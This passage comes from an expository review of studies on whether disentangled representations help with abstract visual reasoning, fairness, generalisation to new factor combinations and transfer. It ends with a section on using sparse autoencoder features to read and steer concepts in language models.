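van Steenkiste, Schmidhuber and colleagues (2019), in *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?*, chose such a task. They generated puzzles like Raven's progressive matrices, a test of human reasoning. Each puzzle is a three-by-three grid of pictures with the last one missing, and the solver picks the missing picture from six candidates. In every row, between one and three factors stay constant. If each of the first two rows shows a single object colour, for example, the missing picture must match the object colour in the third row.

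They trained 360 encoders without labels on pictures from Shapes3D and a modified dSprites, using the same six methods as the large study. For each encoder, they then trained ten networks to solve puzzles using the encoder's codes, for a total of 3,600 networks. Each network trained for 100,000 steps, with 32 new puzzles per step.

During the first 20,000 training steps, the BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores correlated strongly with accuracy on the puzzles. DCI disentanglement correlated slightly less, and MIG and SAP only weakly. By the end of training, no score correlated strongly with accuracy, and reconstruction error predicted it better. More separated codes thus sped up learning, but networks trained for long enough could largely make up for a mixed code. Even the faster learning took many samples, since 20,000 steps amount to 640,000 puzzles.

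The early advantage is hard to explain by information content alone. Most encoders reconstructed the pictures well, and the FactorVAE score predicted early performance much better than reconstruction error did. The score also predicted performance well within both the more accurate and the less accurate half of the models. In a separate test, networks given the true factor values did well after only a few steps, which is direct evidence that an ideal code helps.

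It is less clear which property of the learned codes helped. Van Steenkiste and colleagues note that the most successful scores, BetaVAE and FactorVAE, mainly measure modularity, whereas MIG and SAP mainly measure compactness. They did not test Ridgeway and Mozer's modularity score. But Sepliarskaia and colleagues showed that the BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores can be perfect even for thoroughly mixed codes. Another explanation is that these two scores resemble the task, since both depend on detecting which factor stayed the same across several pictures, as a solver must do in each row of a puzzle.

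Locatello and colleagues repeated the Shapes3D experiment with Ada-GVAE, the method that learns from pairs of pictures. Models with a lower reconstruction error on the pairs led to clearly better reasoning, but again only when the solver had been trained on relatively few puzzles. Someone who can collect pairs could therefore select a useful encoder for this task without factor labels.

### Fairness

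A mixed code can lead to unfair predictions even when the sensitive factor is unrelated to the property being predicted. Suppose the target y and the sensitive factor s are independent coin flips, each 0 or 1, and the code stores only their sum. A sum of 0 means that y is 0, a sum of 2 means that y is 1, and a sum of 1 means that y is equally likely to be either. A classifier that predicts 1 with the probability implied by the sum does so 25% of the time when s is 0 and 75% when s is 1. This violates demographic parity, which requires predictions to have the same distribution for every value of the sensitive factor. If the code had a separate dimension for y, the classifier could always be right and its predictions would not depend on s.

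Locatello, Abbati and colleagues (2019), in *On the Fairness of Disentangled Representations*, tested this idea on the 12,600 models from the conference version of the large study. For each pair of factors, they treated one as the target and the other as the sensitive factor, and trained boosted trees on 10,000 examples to predict the target. Their unfairness score is the average shift in the distribution of predictions when the sensitive factor is fixed at each of its values. In the coin-flip example, the share of "1" answers moves from 50% overall to 25% or 75%, so the unfairness is 25%. On five of the seven data sets, the least fair codes scored 15–25%.

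Every score except modularity was consistently associated with fairer predictions. DCI disentanglement had the strongest association, followed by MIG. However, the factors in these data sets are independent, so a classifier that is always right is also fair. A score could therefore be associated with fairness only because it is associated with accuracy.

To check this, Locatello and colleagues compared each model with the five models closest to it in accuracy. They subtracted the neighbours' average scores and unfairness from the model's own, then correlated the differences. The association was weaker but generally persisted, except for MIG, DCI disentanglement, SAP and modularity on SmallNORB, and for the BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores on Shapes3D. This is some of the best evidence that MIG predicts a benefit beyond information content, although the result depends on the data set and the collection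 of models.

A user may not need a disentanglement score to get much of this benefit. When the team trained classifiers on many codes, the most accurate classifier was fairer than a randomly chosen one in 84.2% of trials. Selecting a classifier this way requires many different codes and labels for the target, but no labels for the sensitive factor.

### When the factors are correlated

These fairness results apply only to independent factors. In the fruit collection from earlier, all bananas are yellow and half the apples are. A perfect classifier using a perfect code would label 100% of bananas and 50% of apples as yellow, compared with 75% of all the fruit. With the type of fruit as the sensitive factor, the unfairness is 25% even though the code separates type from colour. Disentanglement can stop a classifier from confusing two properties, but it can't remove a real difference between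 groups.

Träuble and colleagues nevertheless argue that correlated factors should have separate dimensions. They give the example of foot length and body height, which tend to rise together. A model might store both in one "size" dimension, which works as long as the relationship stays the same, but it may differ if the model is trained on people of one sex and age group and later used on others. Separate dimensions would also let a user change one property while keeping the other fixed, or leave a sensitive property out of a decision.

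Träuble and colleagues' unsupervised models usually mixed strongly correlated factors, so deleting the dimension that seems to encode the sensitive factor would leave part of that factor in other dimensions. Across their full study of 4,260 models, they report two remedies. One uses a small number of labels to realign the mixed dimensions after training, and the other trains Ada-GVAE on pairs of pictures.

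Träuble and colleagues found that models whose dimensions mixed correlated factors could still generalise to combinations of those factors that were absent from the training data. Generalising to new combinations may therefore depend on more than the separation that the scores measure.

### Recognising new combinations

A model that has separated colour from shape should recognise a yellow circle after seeing only blue circles and yellow squares. In 2021, Montero and colleagues tested this kind of generalisation on dSprites and Shapes3D by checking how well models reconstructed unfamiliar pictures. The models mostly failed, and their degree of disentanglement made no difference. *Vector-based Representation is the Key* (2023) reports that a later study by Xu and colleagues, which chose the missing combinations at random, also found no positive link between disentanglement and generalisation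 for VAE-based methods. In some cases the more disentangled models did worse.

Mahon and colleagues object that reconstructions test the decoder as well as the encoder. A blurred picture of a yellow circle could come from a good code and a poor decoder. In the 2023 preprint of their paper, they therefore tested the codes directly:

1. Choose a shape and a size, and remove every picture that combines them.
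2. Train a model on the remaining pictures.
3. Train a small neural network to predict the factors from the codes of those pictures.
4. Test it on the codes of the removed pictures.

The models still performed poorly. On Shapes3D, the network using a β-TCVAE's codes identified both shape and size in 18% of the new combinations, after an adjustment for guessing. The figure was 99.9% when the test pictures were a random sample. The best model, which had used some labels, reached 30% on new combinations. On dSprites and MPI3D, hardly any model did better than guessing.

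Unlike Montero and colleagues, they found that disentanglement scores were associated with success. The table shows the correlation between each score and accuracy on new combinations. Single-neuron classification, their own score, measures how well one matched code dimension predicts each factor. Neuron knockout is the score described earlier.

| Score | All three data sets | Shapes3D only |
|---|---|---|
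| Single-neuron classification | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Neuron knockout | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| MIG | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| SAP | 0.31 | 0.73 |
| IRS | 0.11 | 0.67 |
| DCI disentanglement | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| DCI completeness | 0.41 | 0.82 |
| DCI informativeness | 0.54 | 0.74 |

The Shapes3D column is more informative, because accuracy on the other two data sets was too close to chance to reveal a relationship. On Shapes3D, MIG and DCI completeness, which both measure compactness, predicted accuracy well, while DCI disentanglement was the weakest predictor of the eight scores. In the reasoning puzzles, the scores that mainly measure compactness predicted performance less well than the others, so the most useful property may depend on the task.

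The evidence comes from only six kinds of model. The averages in the preprint give a correlation of about 0.90 between single-neuron classification and accuracy on Shapes3D. The correlation falls to about 0.67 without the partly supervised model that ranked first on both. The published 2024 version keeps the general conclusion that performance was poor but correlated, to varying degrees, with most scores.

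Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, ran a broader test with 17 approaches and more than 2,000 models. They trained the models on about 30% of each data set and tested them on pictures with new combinations of factor values, values between those seen in training, or values outside that range. Four of the approaches were disentanglement methods (the β-VAE, Ada-GVAE, SlowVAE and PCL), each followed by a small network trained with labels to predict the factors. The others were networks trained directly on the labels, some after earlier training on a large collection of photographs.

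All the approaches struggled, especially on the real photographs in MPI3D. For values outside the training range, the models tended to predict values closer to the training average. For example, a model that had seen only small and medium objects would underestimate the size of a large one. When only one factor was unfamiliar, the models still predicted the others fairly accurately. The disentanglement methods did worse overall than the networks trained directly on labels.

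Among the disentanglement methods, DCI disentanglement had a correlation of 0.63 with accuracy, though this varied between data sets and types of test. Schott and colleagues computed the score on the codes of both training and test pictures. An encoder that fails on the test pictures will therefore usually get a lower score, so the correlation doesn't show that a score from training pictures alone can predict success on new ones.

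They also replaced the encoder with one that gave a perfectly disentangled code for every test picture. The prediction network then explained at least 99% of the variance in the factors. A correct code is enough for accurate prediction, but this is almost true by definition, since the network only had to read off values that the code already contained. The hard part is training an encoder that still produces correct codes for unfamiliar pictures.

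### When only the predictor meets something new

A predictor generalises more easily to a new kind of picture if the encoder has already seen that kind. In *On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings*, Dittadi, Träuble and colleagues distinguished this case from the one where the pictures are new to both, using their simulated pictures of a robot finger and a cube. In one experiment, the encoder had seen cubes of all eight colours, but the predictors of the cube's position and other factors were trained only on red cubes and tested on the other seven colours.

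Separating the factors can help a predictor when the test data differ from its training data. Suppose one code dimension equals a cube's position plus a tenth of its hue, with both scaled to run from 0 to 1. A predictor of position trained only on red cubes, which have a hue of 0, learns to output the value of this dimension. On cubes with a hue of 0.5, its predictions are too high by 0.05. If the dimension held only the position, the predictor would not make this error.

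Dittadi and colleagues trained 1,080 β-VAEs, half on single images and half on pairs of images that differed in one factor. They conclude that disentanglement is a good predictor of downstream performance when the data are new to the downstream model but not to the encoder. Schott and colleagues compared their own results with Dittadi's for the harder case, in which the data are new to the encoder too, and describe the link in both studies as slight.

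The choice of score mattered in this study too, because MIG and DCI disentanglement distinguished the well-separated models from the others, whereas SAP and the modularity score did not. Only models trained on pairs reached high disentanglement, and 29% of those models had a DCI disentanglement above 0.99. Comparing all 1,080 models therefore also compares two kinds of training, so the results give little evidence of what a higher score would bring among purely unsupervised models.

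Whether disentanglement helps models handle new combinations of factors is still disputed. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) calls the link unclear and cites later work by Montero and colleagues, in which highly disentangled models still failed on new combinations when the factors interacted. In dSprites, for example, the effect of moving a shape depends on its size. An encoder that separates size from position in familiar images may not have learned how the two together determine an unfamiliar one.

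### Moving to other data sets and real images

A code learned on synthetic pictures might also be useful on other data. *Transferring disentangled representations* (2024) tested encoders on data sets they had not learned from. Without further training, an encoder trained on coloured dSprites allowed a classifier to identify the wall and floor colours in Shapes3D, even from a single code dimension. Factors with a smaller effect on the picture were harder to identify. In another test, where colour was new to the encoder, further training improved predictions from the whole code more than predictions from one dimension, which suggests that the encoder spread colour over several dimensions.

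The microscopy study by Dapueto and colleagues, described at the beginning, is a more realistic test because its target images come from laboratory work. It can show whether a transferred code is useful for classifying cells. But its disentanglement scores come only from synthetic data, so it cannot show whether a higher MIG or modularity score on the microscope images would make the code more useful.

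### Reading and changing concepts in language models

Researchers who study language models face a related problem. The numbers inside a trained model rarely correspond to single concepts, so they often use a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites these numbers as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They hope that each feature will stand for one concept and that changing it will change only that concept.

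Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested this with two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. They generated sentences with known labels for four concepts: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder on 382,459 of these sentences and evaluated the features on another 1,007.

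The features looked well separated when measured with an extended version of DCI. Most carried information about only one concept, and simple classifiers could recover every concept from all the features together. However, completeness was low, and predicting a concept as well as possible generally took about ten features. The representation was therefore modular but not compact. Its MIG would probably have been low, because MIG penalises having several features carry information about the same concept.

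The team then tested whether they could change the concepts separately. For each concept, they set the most strongly correlated feature to five times its highest normal value and measured the effect on every concept at a point near the model's output. Since the features had scored well on disentanglement, the team expected each change to affect mainly the concept it targeted.

Trying to change one concept usually affected several. Mueller and colleagues define selectivity as the size of the intended effect divided by the sum of all the effects on other concepts. Average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84 across three kinds of autoencoder and both language models. At 0.25, the side effects add up to four times the intended effect. That sum covers up to nine other values, such as "past tense" and "positive sentiment", so a typical side effect would be about half as large as the intended one.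 Selectivity was much higher than average for some concepts, so selective control was possible but unreliable.

When the team changed two features at once, the result was almost exactly the sum of their separate effects (R² between 0.98 and 1.00), so the side effects did not come from features interfering with each other. For example, if increasing the "science" feature raises the log-odds of positive sentiment by 1 and increasing the "past tense" feature raises them by 0.5, increasing both would raise them by about 1.5. The combined effect is predictable, even though each feature changes sentiment as well as its own concept.

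One possible reason is that the features that detect a concept in a sentence may differ from the features that control it in the output. A disentanglement score measures which concepts a feature responds to, not what the rest of the language model does with that feature. This gap is smaller in a VAE, where the decoder turns the code directly into a picture and a latent traversal shows the effect of each dimension. The experiment covers only four concepts in artificially generated sentences, so it can't establish how common such side effects are in ordinary text. It does show that a high modularity score doesn't guarantee that each concept can be controlled separately. Testing for separate control requires changing the features and measuring every concept that might be affected.
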